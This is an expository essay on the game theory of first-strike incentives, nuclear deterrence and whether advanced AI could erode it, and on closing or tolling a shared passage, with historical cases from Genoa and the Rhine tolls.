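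Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to fire, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. Clearing one hurdle often makes another harder. Missile submarines survive well because they are hidden and moving, but an order to fire may not reach them. Small missiles are easy to hide but can't carry as many decoys. Spreading bombers over more bases helps only up to a point, since by his figures a missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy a squadron worth half a billion over five years.

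Every weapon depends on the order to fire, so a single communications failure could stop them all. Suppose a country has ten weapons, each with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five hurdles that follow an attack. Each weapon then has about a one-in-three chance of getting through. If the weapons fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 2 percent. If they either all receive the order or all miss it, that chance rises to about 20 percent, even though each weapon is as likely to get through as before. If one hit is enough to ruin the attacker, the attacker is then about ten times as likely to escape ruin.

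It also matters whose forces are vulnerable, and the answer is less obvious than it looks. Suppose A can disarm B with probability 0.9, while B can disarm A with probability only 0.5. A strike is worth 35 to A, which is more than the 30 from peace. B can work this out, and would rather strike at −25 than wait for −100. If each is equally likely to get its blow in first, A can expect (35 − 100)/2, or −32.5. A would have been much better off if B's forces had been safe. (If A could be certain of moving first, it would still prefer the strike.)

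Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, concluded that a side in A's position should visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack or, if necessary, pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling presented such cooperation with a potential enemy as part of sound military policy rather than a renunciation of it.

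By the same reasoning, disarmament can increase the danger, as Schelling noted of limits on missile numbers. Suppose a missile destroys the missile it is aimed at four times out of five. If each side has 50, an all-out first strike leaves the victim with about 10. If a treaty cuts both sides to 10, the same kind of strike leaves about 2. The smaller forces are more dangerous if 10 surviving missiles could ruin the attacker but 2 could not.

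Defences can have a similar effect. Wohlstetter explained in a reply published in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a force able to blunt a badly planned attack may look like preparation for a first strike, unless its owner also has a very strong second strike. B can see that A could limit the damage from retaliation, but cannot tell whether A plans to strike first and rely on its defences afterwards.

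### When an advantage does not lead to war

A crisis can end without war even when it is better to strike first than to be struck first. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) constructed games in which striking first brings an advantage but nobody ever attacks. He identified four general conditions that together ensure this stability. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on how several factors interact.

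Adding a third option to the passage model can remove the gain from striking first. So far, a side in a crisis could only strike or wait. Suppose it can also back down, which reliably ends the crisis and leaves it with a future worth 10. If p = 0.5 and the side thinks there is a 60 percent chance of being attacked, waiting is worth −48, striking −25 and backing down 10. It therefore backs down, even though striking is still far better than being struck. It would attack only if p were above 0.73, however likely it thought an attack was.

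But backing down must bring safety. If the side thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that its rival will attack anyway, striking becomes its best choice again. A government that demands concessions from a frightened rival must therefore make a believable promise to stop there.

The two sides might also settle the dispute before either has to back down. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a lesson from an online course, preemptive war is rare and occurs when the advantages of striking first outweigh the losses from war and leave no division that both sides would accept. In the passage model, the two sides have 60 to divide. If each can disarm the other with probability 0.9, each will demand at least 35, for a total of 70. If A's chance is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, B can offer A 36 and keep 24, and both prefer that to war. A settlement is therefore harder to reach when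 both sides are highly and equally vulnerable than when one has a large advantage, as long as the weaker side is willing to give up the larger share and the stronger believes it will keep doing so.

At p = 0.8 each side demands only 20, so plenty of settlements remain, though fewer than if striking were hopeless. With fewer settlements available, misjudging what the other side will accept is more dangerous. Small changes in the set-up can also matter. *Crisis stability games* (1993) solved two richer versions of a model of escalation and found that the outcome could switch from restraint to preemption depending on the game's structure and payoffs. The percentages in the passage model are no more reliable than the payoffs used to calculate them.

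### What new arrivals lack

Two rivals that have just gained a decisive capability may each be able to ruin the other but have nothing that would survive an attack. They also have little evidence about the value of p.

The early nuclear period is the best evidence available, although the United States and the Soviet Union got the bomb four years apart, not simultaneously. Mutual deterrence took much longer to develop. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates the American monopoly to 1945–1952, a "delicate balance" to 1953–1961, and American superiority to 1962–1967. According to the page, both countries had a secure second-strike capability only from 1968, nineteen years after the first Soviet test.

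Planners knew surprisingly little about their own weapons. Wohlstetter reports that his colleagues reviewed early claims about missiles and aircraft and found that nearly all the errors were optimistic. The less people had known about a system, the more optimistic they had been. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, had grown from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Secrecy made outsiders' judgments worse. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate in physics with wartime experience of military research, wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. By 1958 it was widely known that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, which undermined much of his argument that the balance was stable.

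Warning was also poor, especially at bases close to the Soviet Union. A bomber crew could take off on an uncertain alarm, with orders to turn back unless told to continue, but nobody could reliably recall a missile. A government could therefore launch bombers on weak evidence and lose only some fuel. With missiles, it had to wait for better evidence and risk losing them, or fire and risk starting a war by mistake.

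Neither side knew exactly where the other's threshold lay, and Wohlstetter stressed that it could move. A surprise attack could seem the smaller risk to Soviet leaders who faced defeat in a war on their periphery, or a revolt that might spread from the satellite states to Russia. In the passage model, this means peace is worth less. If its value falls from 30 to 0, a side that doesn't fear attack will strike once p exceeds 0.67 instead of 0.87. Closing the passage would also lower the threshold.

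Washington and Moscow also took until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to set up a direct link, the "hotline". Hermann, writing on Soviet–American crisis stability in the 1980s, still found the two countries' command systems a cause for concern, and reported general agreement that stability would improve if both countries were confident that these systems could survive an attack. Two rivals that reached a decisive capability at the same time would start without any of this equipment or experience, and if the technology moved fast, they might not have nineteen years to acquire it.

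### Would advanced AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

The nuclear powers eventually acquired secure second strikes, but Tan's model of the race to deploy AGI assumes that no second strike exists. How well that assumption fits a future contest between the United States and China depends on whether advanced AI would raise p against forces built to keep it low.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. They consider a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. This would let one country dictate terms to the rest. But they see reasons for doubt. The weapons are old, simple and not connected to networks, and many are in submarines scattered across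 the oceans. Better sensors cannot recover engine noise lost in churning seawater. They find attacks on the systems that transmit launch orders more plausible.

Their more original worry is about how governments would respond. In the United States only the president can order a launch, as far as the public knows, so a country that feared its leader could be assassinated by drone might give that power to more people. Others might install "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. All of these would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

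The passage model can show how a dead-hand system could stop the two governments from choosing war and still leave them worse off. Suppose the system cuts p from 0.8 to 0.5 but raises the chance of an accidental attack from 1 percent to 5 percent. The fear needed to provoke a deliberate strike rises from 8 to 42 percent, so neither side has much reason to preempt. But the value of peace to the rival falls from 28.7 to 23.5 because an accidental catastrophe is more likely.

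In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon is much more confident that mutual vulnerability would survive. To escape it, a country would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation in the real world, so even an extremely capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

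A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a strike has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must succeed. For p to reach 0.87, each step could fail only about once in 7,000 tries. If each step failed once in 1,000 tries, p would be about 0.37. Attackers can improve these odds by assigning several weapons to each target. But the defender can add decoys, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's work on why combining data from many sensors may become computationally impossible as decoys multiply.

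Fearon thinks a defender would have many other countermeasures. It could better isolate its command systems from outside networks, use printed tables of random codes, or choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If missile defences became excellent, it could smuggle small weapons into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. Fearon grants that an AI able to brainwash or extort a country's leaders would defeat these precautions, but says there might then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

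Fearon shows that p is unlikely to reach the level at which a country would attack out of the blue. But he thinks AI might well produce a smaller improvement in the odds of a first strike against current forces, and that the greater risk would then come from reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. In the passage model, a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves a premeditated strike unattractive, at −25 against the 30 from peace, but lowers the fear needed to trigger a strike from 88 to 42 percent. Countermeasures could reverse the change, though Fearon says their speed would depend on politics and organization. Attackers would face delays too, since a weapon designed by AI still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions before anybody can use it.

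Even if p is low, the side with better AI could gain a great deal. Goldstein and Salib expect that side to win proxy wars, because a nuclear threat is credible only when the stakes are high enough. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Kreps is more concerned with q than with p. She argues that crises escalate mostly because rivals misread each other. Because progress in AI is so hard to observe, she considers the ambiguous years before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She cites 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba and to several near misses.

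That history fits Kreps's argument about uncertainty better than her argument about timing. The Korean War and the Cuban crisis came after both countries had the bomb, so getting it did not end the ambiguity. Kreps expects AGI to be different because it could help dispel the ambiguity. Governments could use it to simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how an opponent might react. If rivals used similar methods, they might at least agree about the likely consequences of a move. She assumes that they could observe some of each other's progress, such as through published evaluations and the scale of training, and she concedes that a country that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage.

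Fearon gives a reason to doubt these simulations. Wars between nuclear powers are so rare and so different from each other that there is no real test data for forecasting them. An AI might produce better predictions than human analysts or seriously misleading ones, and it would be very hard to tell which. This lack of tests should discourage a government from trusting either its plan for a disarming strike or a forecast that its rival will hold back.

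## Why a side would close a passage that both use

Secure retaliation may keep A and B from attacking each other, but either could still close the passage. Suppose for now that neither can strike, so each decides only whether to leave the passage open.

Either side can close the passage alone, so it stays open only if both refrain. This makes an open passage what economists call a *weakest-link* good, a shared benefit whose size equals the smallest contribution anybody makes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, found that people undersupply such goods less than they undersupply goods to which everybody's contributions simply add up, because somebody who gives nothing to a weakest-link good loses the benefit and cannot rely on what the others give. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested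 this prediction and found strong support for it.

Hirshleifer's rule assumes that everyone gets the same amount of the good. This is true of the passage if closing it stops both sides' ships, so the hopeful result applies to indiscriminate closure. But if A can turn back B's ships and keep its own moving, A still benefits from the passage after closing it to B. The result is therefore little help in predicting selective closure.

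### Shutting out the rival, or everybody

In the passage model, a selective closure raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 for as long as B does nothing about it. An indiscriminate closure leaves A with at most 1, because A then gets only what is available without the passage, and wrecking the passage may lower A's payoff further. Over the whole future, an indiscriminate closure would cut A's payoff from 30 to 10 or less.

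Medieval Genoa practised selective closure for generations. According to Eli Heckscher's *Mercantilism*, the city tried from the early twelfth century to keep the ports of what is now southern France out of trade on the open sea, especially with the Levant, where Genoa itself traded. It later treated Pisa and other ports on Italy's west coast the same way. In 1153 nearby Savona had to agree that every ship bound for Sardinia or Barcelona would sail from Genoa, carry Genoese merchants, and unload at Genoa on its return. Venice adopted the policy about a century after Genoa, enforced it more thoroughly, and kept it with little change until Napoleon overthrew the republic.

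To close the passage only to its rival B, side A must be able to tell B's traffic from its own. Genoa could do this by making ships call at its port, whereas a simple minefield sinks any ship that touches it. Neutral merchants add a further difficulty because some of those A lets through will sell to B, so A has to police them or shut them out as well. Each extra exclusion makes the closure less selective and reduces A's own trade.

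A side might threaten to close the passage to everyone, even though closure would hurt it too, because closure may hurt its rival more. Suppose each side gets 3 per period when the passage is open. When it is closed, A still gets 2.5 because it has a bypass, while B has none and gets 1. A therefore loses 0.5 per period from closure and B loses 2. A demands a payment of 0.6 per period and closes the passage until B agrees.

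If B pays, it keeps 2.4 per period, or 24 in all. Resisting is better for B only if A gives up within three periods, whereas A still comes out ahead if B gives in within seven. A can therefore outlast B, and if both know these numbers, B should pay before A closes anything. But B may not know them. If it thinks A's bypass is worth only 1.5, A's threat will look like a bluff, and B's mistake will hurt both sides.

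A side may also threaten to wreck the passage because its rival has shut it out. In the model, B gets 0 if only A's traffic moves and 1 if all traffic stops. Threatening to wreck the passage would be foolish for B while both sides can use it, but the threat becomes believable once A has closed the passage to B, which gives B a way to punish A.

### What a closure costs later

Suppose B answers any closure by closing the passage to A permanently, starting in the next period. Let δ be the discount factor. If A leaves the passage open, it gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). If A closes it, A gets 4 once and 1 in every later period. A therefore leaves it open when

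3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what A gains in the period of the closure, and the denominator is the fall in A's payoff from 4 to 1 when B responds. With the model's discount factor of 0.9, leaving the passage open is worth 30 to A, while closing it is worth only 13. A perfectly patient government would leave it open even if it believed the arrangement had a two-in-three chance of collapsing each period.

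B's threat is believable because closing is B's best reply once A has closed. But the condition makes an open passage only possible, not certain, since both sides keeping it closed is still an equilibrium at any discount factor.

The condition also assumes that neither side knows when the game will end. If both know that the passage will become worthless after period 20, perhaps because a canal will open, both close it in period 20 because neither has future use of it to protect. In period 19 each expects that and closes too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment suggests that people don't reason this strictly. Still, a government that announces when its bypass will be finished gives its rival a date to plan around.

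The table shows how much the result depends on B's ability to respond and A's ability to do without the passage. In every row, leaving the passage open is worth 30 to A.

| Situation | Value to A of closing | Lowest discount factor at which A leaves the passage open |
|---|---|---|
| B answers after one period | 13 | 0.333 |
| B answers after ten periods | 29.5 | 0.896 |
| B answers after eleven periods | 30.6 | 0.905 |
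| A has a bypass worth 2 | 22 | 0.5 |
| A has a bypass worth 2.95 | 30.6 | 0.952 |
| B can never answer | 40 | None is high enough |

B may need time to notice a closure, prove it, or organize a response. If A receives its payoff of 4 for k periods before B responds, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.9, k can be at most 10. That gives B ample time to respond to a blockade that everybody can see, but less margin against salami tactics such as a slow tightening of inspections.

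Small closures raise a second difficulty. Suppose A's inspections amount to a fifth of a full closure, so that A gains 0.2 per period and B loses 0.6. If B answered by closing the passage altogether, it would get 1 per period instead of the 2.4 it still has, so A has little reason to believe that threat. B can credibly threaten equal inspections, which would leave each side with 2.6. The required discount factor is then 0.2/(3.2 − 2.6), which is again 1/3. A matching response therefore deters a small closure just as effectively as total closure deters a total one, provided B can measure what A is doing.

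**Bypass.** If A has a substitute worth b per period when both sides have closed the passage, B's response hurts it less. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(4 − b).

Suppose A's discount factor is δ = 0.9. If b = 2, A leaves the passage open, because doing so requires a discount factor of only 0.5. If b = 2.95, the requirement rises to about 0.95, and A closes the passage. The bypass is still slightly worse than the open passage, but the one-time payoff of 4 outweighs the small loss that follows. A switches from leaving the passage open to closing it when b reaches about 2.89.

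A government can therefore make a passage less safe by preparing sensibly for its closure. If A builds a pipeline or stockpile so that B can't blackmail it, A has little reason left to keep the passage open. B can foresee this, and if it expects A to close the passage next period, it gets 1 by closing too and 0 by waiting. So the side that needs the passage more may close it first.

A small payment from B would prevent the closure. With b = 2.95, A gains only about 0.55 from closing the passage, counted over the whole future, while B loses more than 20. If B paid A about 0.06 per period for as long as the passage stayed open, A would leave it open. The two would need to be on good enough terms to arrange the payment, and B would need to be sure that A wouldn't demand more later.

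If A can permanently close the passage to B alone and B can do nothing about it, closing gives A 4 per period indefinitely. That is worth 40 to A, compared with 30 for keeping the passage open, so A closes it, and greater patience doesn't change that. Savona was roughly in B's position, and so were the smaller ports under Venice. If both sides could close the passage this way, each would want to do it first.

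Even a rather unreliable means of closing the passage can protect B's own access to it. If B has a 40 percent chance of imposing a lasting counter-closure from the next period on, closing is worth 29.2 to A, just under the 30 it gets by restraint. Without any such means, B could offer A at least 1 per period to keep the passage open. B would still gain at that rate, since an open passage is worth 3 per period to it and a closed one nothing. Otherwise B must look for a way to hurt A outside the passage, and the most drastic is a strike.

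### Mistaken closures and forgiveness

So far we have assumed that B knows whether A closed the passage. In practice, a shipment may be late because of a storm, a broken lock gate, an overzealous port official, or an order from A's government. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in each period that an accident looks like a closure. If B responds by closing the passage permanently, the chance that it is still open after twenty periods is about 36 percent, even though neither side ever wanted to close it.

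A shorter response avoids much of this loss. In the next table, both sides keep the passage closed for a fixed time after each real or apparent closure, then reopen it.

| Length of the response | Value of leaving the passage open | Value of deliberately closing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 29.1 | 28.5 |
| 2 periods | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| 5 periods | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| Permanent | 23.8 | 13.0 |

Each length of response in the table deters a deliberate closure. The permanent response does so by a much larger margin than necessary, and it leaves each side more than 5 worse off than the shortest does, because accidents also trigger it. But the shortest has a margin of only 0.6, which a modest bypass or a slightly larger gain from closing would eliminate. A two-period response may be better for a government that isn't sure of its estimates.

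The longer B takes to detect a closure, the longer its response must last. If A can benefit from a closure for ten periods before B notices, and there are no false alarms, B must keep the passage closed for 26 periods to cancel A's gain. Better monitoring reduces accidental closures and also allows B to use a milder punishment.

A threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe. Once both sides have closed the passage, each could gain 2 per period by reopening it, and some later government will probably notice. If A already expects B to relent after a few periods, B loses little by announcing a limited response from the start, and A then knows that it will gain something by complying.

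If each side answers a closure with a closure, one mistake can start a cycle. If B mistakes an accident for a closure and closes the passage for one period, A may close it in the next period in response, and B then responds to A. The two take turns shutting each other out and average 2 per period instead of 3. Either could end the cycle by not responding to one closure.

B can overlook some closures and still deter A. A gains 1 from a one-period closure. If both sides then close the passage for one period, A loses 2, which is worth 1.8 today. B could therefore overlook four closures in ten, chosen at random, and A would still lose on average by closing. The choice has to be unpredictable, because A would close the passage whenever it knew B would not respond.

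### Charging instead of closing

A side can also keep out part of the traffic by charging a toll, which earns it money from the ships that still come through. But if two sides can each charge the same ships, both may end up worse off than if a single toll-keeper set the charge.

The problem is the complementary monopoly that Augustin Cournot analyzed in the nineteenth century. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) explains it with a car park beside a village. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both to get in. The paper calls this an *anticommons*, a term borrowed from the legal scholar Michael Heller for the reverse of a commons, where too many people may refuse the use of something. Heller's example was Moscow in the 1990s, where shops stood empty because a tenant needed the agreement of several agencies, while traders worked from kiosks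 on the pavement outside.

The same reasoning applies to ships owned by neither A nor B. In a simple model, a share 1 − P of the possible traffic passes when the total toll is P, and running the passage costs nothing. A single owner of the passage earns P(1 − P), which is highest at a toll of 1/2, when half the traffic passes and revenue is 1/4.

Now let A and B each charge their own toll. If they split the single owner's toll and charge 1/4 each, each earns 0.125. But A can do better by raising its toll to 3/8. Some traffic goes away, and A's revenue still rises to about 0.141 while B's falls to about 0.094. B has the same temptation. When B charges P₂, A's best toll is

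P₁ = (1 − P₂)/2,

and the same holds for B with the tolls exchanged. The only pair of tolls that satisfies both equations is 1/3 and 1/3. The total toll is then 2/3, a third of the traffic passes, and joint revenue falls from 1/4 to 2/9. Shippers pay more, fewer of them travel, and the toll-keepers earn less. Each toll-keeper gets the whole of its own increase but bears only part of the loss from the ships that it drives away.

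With n independent owners, each charges 1/(n + 1), and the losses grow quickly.

| Independent toll-keepers | Total toll | Share of traffic that passes | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.222 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 8% | 0.071 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 3% | 0.031 |

Buchanan and Yoon assumed that the toll-keepers don't trust each other enough to agree on a joint price. If they meet repeatedly, they may agree on one for the same reason that A and B may keep the passage open. If any cheating sends everybody back to independent tolls permanently, two toll-keepers can sustain the single owner's price when their discount factor is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Twelve toll-keepers need a discount factor of about 0.78, because each has a smaller share of the agreed revenue and more to gain by cheating.

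But A and B are rivals and may care about more than revenue. Buchanan and Yoon warned that a zealot with the power to exclude might ignore any offer of compensation. In a milder version of the problem, each side counts a loss of 1 to its rival as a gain of w to itself, and so charges 1/(3 − w). At w = 0, when each cares only about its own revenue, the toll is 1/3. At w = 0.5, each charges 0.4 and only a fifth of the traffic passes. At w = 1, when hurting the rival is worth as much as earning money, each charges 1/2, the total reaches 1, and nothing passes. Tolls set by two hostile governments could therefore close a passage completely, even if neither government ordered it closed.

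A bypass for the shippers works much better here than a bypass for one of the rivals. Suppose every shipper could use a road at an extra cost of 0.4. No ship would then pay a total toll above 0.4, so A and B might settle on 0.2 each. Sixty percent of the traffic would use the river, and joint revenue would be 0.24. That is more than the 0.222 they earn when shippers have no alternative, because without the road A and B set their tolls too high to maximize joint revenue. The road can also take nearly all their traffic if they fail to keep the total toll below 0.4.

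### Tolls on the Rhine

The Rhine is the classic historical test, because many lords held castles along it and a merchant travelling its whole length had to pay tolls at one after another. Gardner, Gaston and Masson (2002), in *Tolling the Rhine in 1254*, count 79 places on the river and its tributaries that collected tolls at some time between 800 and 1800.

Far fewer stations operated at once. Only the Holy Roman Emperor could grant the right to collect a toll, and a new emperor could refuse to renew it. Emperors usually kept the number of stations low, and in 1250 there were 12 between Mainz and Cologne. In 1241 the standard toll for an average ship was 8 denarii, about 5.4 grams of silver. If all 12 stations had charged it, a ship would have paid about 65 grams of silver on that stretch.

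This is how a single owner should behave. An emperor who sold or gave away toll rights had a stake in the total revenue they could yield, and one more station would have reduced the value of the others. A lord with a castle had no stake in that total. In the model, a thirteenth toll-keeper always earns something, mostly at the expense of the other twelve, so new ones should appear as soon as nobody can stop them.

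Something like this apparently happened after 1250, when the Empire had no effective emperor for more than twenty years. The online encyclopedia WordDisk describes a sharp rise in the number of toll stations then, along with barons who robbed ships, stole them, or kidnapped people. In 1254 about a hundred cities, joined by several princes and bishops, formed the Rhine League to suppress them. This is weak evidence for the theory, although the sequence fits it well. It comes from an encyclopedia summary without traffic figures, and the robbery and kidnapping would have reduced trade on the river whatever the tolls were.

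It is less clear that the toll-keepers ruined each other as the simple model predicts. According to *Three Short Observations on the Economics of Waterways* (2013), a blog post, Gardner and his co-authors conclude that the toll-keepers colluded to maximize their joint profit, even though they made their decisions separately. That is plausible for bishops and noble families who expected to hold the same castles for generations and could therefore meet the 0.78 threshold for twelve toll-keepers. The standard toll also suggests collusion, though the emperor may have imposed it.

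Later evidence from the Rhine allows a rough check of the model's predictions. Spaulding (2011), in *Revolutionary France and the Transformation of the Rhine*, cites a Prussian report that 29 stations were collecting tolls above the Dutch border in 1801, while other historians give totals of 30 or 32. With 30 independent toll-keepers, the model predicts that 3 percent of the possible traffic would survive. But Timothy Blanning, whom Spaulding cites, thought tolls might have reduced traffic by up to half, which is the reduction the model predicts for a single owner.

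So tolls reduced traffic on the Rhine much less than they should have if the toll-keepers had acted independently. The toll-keepers may have colluded. Another possible reason is that the 30 stations had fewer than 30 owners, and a prince with several stations would have considered how a toll at one reduced traffic at his others. The model also assumes straight-line demand only for convenience, and Blanning's "up to" allows for a smaller effect.

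Roads may have mattered as much as any of this. Spaulding mentions land routes that ran parallel to the river so that merchants could avoid it, and rising tolls in the eighteenth century that pushed traders onto other routes. Long-distance shipping declined gradually in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, although the region's population and economy were growing. The roads thus limited what toll-keepers could charge and took trade that a cheaper river would have kept. Heckscher, in *The Disintegration of the Toll System*, described a similar result for the Middle Ages, when rivers were almost the only natural long-distance routes but tolls made them no more important than artificial routes, and sometimes less.

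Towns wanted more than money from the river. From the fifteenth century, Cologne, Mainz and Strasbourg successfully claimed the right to make passing skippers move certain goods on to boats belonging to the local boatmen's guild. Hiram Kümper explains this as a claim to a monopoly of transport. The closure was selective and aimed at rival carriers, whose boats had to stop while the cargo continued.

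Promises not to add tolls were poorly kept. The Treaty of Münster in 1648 forbade new and unaccustomed tolls on the Rhine, and the Treaty of Rastatt in 1714 forbade new tolls and increases in old ones. Tolls still rose in the eighteenth century, and timber merchants complained of having to pass 20 of them between Andernach and Dordrecht, according to Leendert van Prooije. Probably no one would have gone to war over a small increase at one station, and a merchant who objected could do little except send his goods by road.

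The revenue also made reform hard to accept. Spaulding calculates that tolls on the German Rhine brought in about 2.2 million francs a year between 1816 and 1820, roughly half the annual budget of the Duchy of Nassau, one of the states on its banks. France, whose armies had reached the Rhine, was eventually strong enough to insist on change. An agreement in 1804 created a common toll administration, the Octroi, and Spaulding credits its reforms with an increase in traffic that others have attributed to Napoleon's blockade of British trade. River commerce grew much further in the nineteenth century, but by then engineers were straightening the channel and steamboats had arrived, so it is hard to say how much of that growth came from lower tolls.

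## How the threat of mutual ruin bears on the passage

Suppose A closes the passage to B, and B threatens to answer with an all-out attack. Both have forces that would survive a first strike, so B's chance of disarming A is only 0.2. B's payoff would be −70 from attacking and 0 from accepting the closure. A knows this, so it ignores the threat and keeps the passage closed.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1965 that once neither nuclear power can gain from an all-out attack, each can do the other limited harm with less fear of provoking one. Scholars now call this the *stability–instability paradox*. Mutual deterrence by itself therefore does not keep a passage open, and may make closing it safer. Snyder also saw a case for the opposite view, since limited conflicts can escalate step by step and fear of escalation may discourage states from starting them.

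If B can close the passage to A in return, B does not need to threaten war. Closing the passage is then worth only 13 to A, compared with 30 for leaving it open. Mutual deterrence still helps a little, because it makes it more likely that B will have a next period in which to punish A. Suppose A has a bypass worth 2.8 per period, so that it leaves the passage open only if its discount factor is at least 0.83. The model's factor of 0.9 is high enough, but a one-in-ten chance of war in each period, whatever A did about the passage, would lower the effective factor to 0.81, and A would close the passage.

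The case is harder when B cannot close the passage in return. A gains 10 by closing it (40 instead of 30), B loses everything the passage was worth to it, and B would be foolish to carry out its only strong threat.

### Leaving something to chance

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) treated a threat as a game. One side chooses whether to comply or resist, and the other chooses whether to accept resistance or punish it. Since punishing usually hurts the punisher too, Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave its opponent unsure what a rational government would do, or appear irrational.

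B would be reckless to bind itself irrevocably. Khrushchev once claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin, but Slantchev points out that a fully automatic system turns any false alarm into certain disaster. A busy passage produces many false alarms. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 5 percent per period, a system that launched missiles whenever the passage appeared closed would probably launch within twenty periods, even if A never closed the passage.

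Schelling proposed threatening a *risk* of disaster instead, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers, roped together, who are arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither will jump to win the argument, since both would fall. But one can move about near the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to get them both away from it.

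Slantchev explains the mechanism with an altered game of chess. If one player has a queen across the middle of the board and the other has a knight across, both suffer a disaster worse than losing the game. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the opponent will not make the move that ruins them both. Suppose instead that a referee rolls a die on each turn and the disaster happens only on a six. The opponent might then cross, and both players would face a one-in-six risk on every turn until one of them retreats.

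B could create a similar risk by putting its forces on alert or sending warships to the mouth of the passage. Each step makes it more likely that a nervous crew or a faulty radar will start a war, even though B has not decided to fight one. Slantchev adds that the exact location of the brink must be unknown to everyone. If A knew how far it could safely go, it would go exactly that far.

### How much risk each side will accept

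A side's *critical risk*, a measure that Ellsberg introduced, is the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept rather than give way. Let r be the chance that the crisis ends in ruin. If A holds out and B eventually gives up, A has the passage to itself, which is worth 40. If A reopens the passage it gets 30. A therefore holds out as long as

40(1 − r) − 100r ≥ 30, or r ≤ 10/140, about 7 percent.

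B gets 30 if A reopens the passage and 0 if B gives up, so B holds out as long as

30(1 − r) − 100r ≥ 0, or r ≤ 30/130, about 23 percent.

A crisis with a 10 percent chance of ruin is therefore too dangerous for A but acceptable to B. If both know this, A should reopen the passage before either runs the risk. B has the advantage because it would regain the whole value of the passage, while A would give up only the difference between having the passage to itself and sharing it.

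The threat can work even if ruin would hurt B more than A. If ruin were worth −200 to B instead of −100, B would still accept a risk of up to 13 percent. Slantchev criticizes the common belief that a threat cannot work if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the threatened side. The threatened side compares what it would lose by resisting with what it would lose by complying, and the threatener's losses affect only whether the threat is believable.

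B may not know how stubborn A is. Let x be the chance that A would never reopen the passage, whatever the risk, and suppose that otherwise A has the 7 percent limit. B creates a single risk of ruin, w, and gives up if A doesn't move. The attempt is worth making when

30(1 − x) − 100wx > 0.

With w just above 7 percent, B should make this threat as long as x is below about 81 percent. A threat of certain war (w = 1) would be worth making only if x were below 23 percent. In Slantchev's example, a probabilistic threat helps much less, raising the corresponding limit from 80 to 83 percent. His challenger gets −15 from war and −10 from backing down, so it will back down only if the risk of war is at least 80 percent. In the passage model, ruin is so much worse than reopening that a small risk is enough.

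The outcome also depends on who has to take the next dangerous step. In Slantchev's simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, war is worth −10 to each superpower. Failing to respond to an American attack on the missile sites was worth −15 to the Soviet Union, so an attack would have led to war. The naval blockade left the Soviet Union to choose between running it, which meant war, and turning back, which was worth only −2. Closing a passage gives A the same advantage, since B must either force its way through or accept the closure.

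If A enforces the closure with patrol boats, B can send an escorted convoy and force A to decide whether to fire. A should let the ships through if firing carries more than a 7 percent risk of ruin. If A uses a minefield instead, it has nothing to decide when the convoy arrives, so B must decide whether to take the dangerous next step. But A then can't back down quickly if B raises the risk anyway.

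B could also punish A gradually. Slantchev calls this strategy *limited retaliation*: one side destroys a few things that its opponent values and threatens to destroy more. The opponent has a reason to give in because it still has something to save. A gains 1 per period from the closure, so damage worth 1.5 per period would make reopening the better choice, provided A expected the damage to continue. But A may strike back, and each exchange adds to the risk of a larger war.

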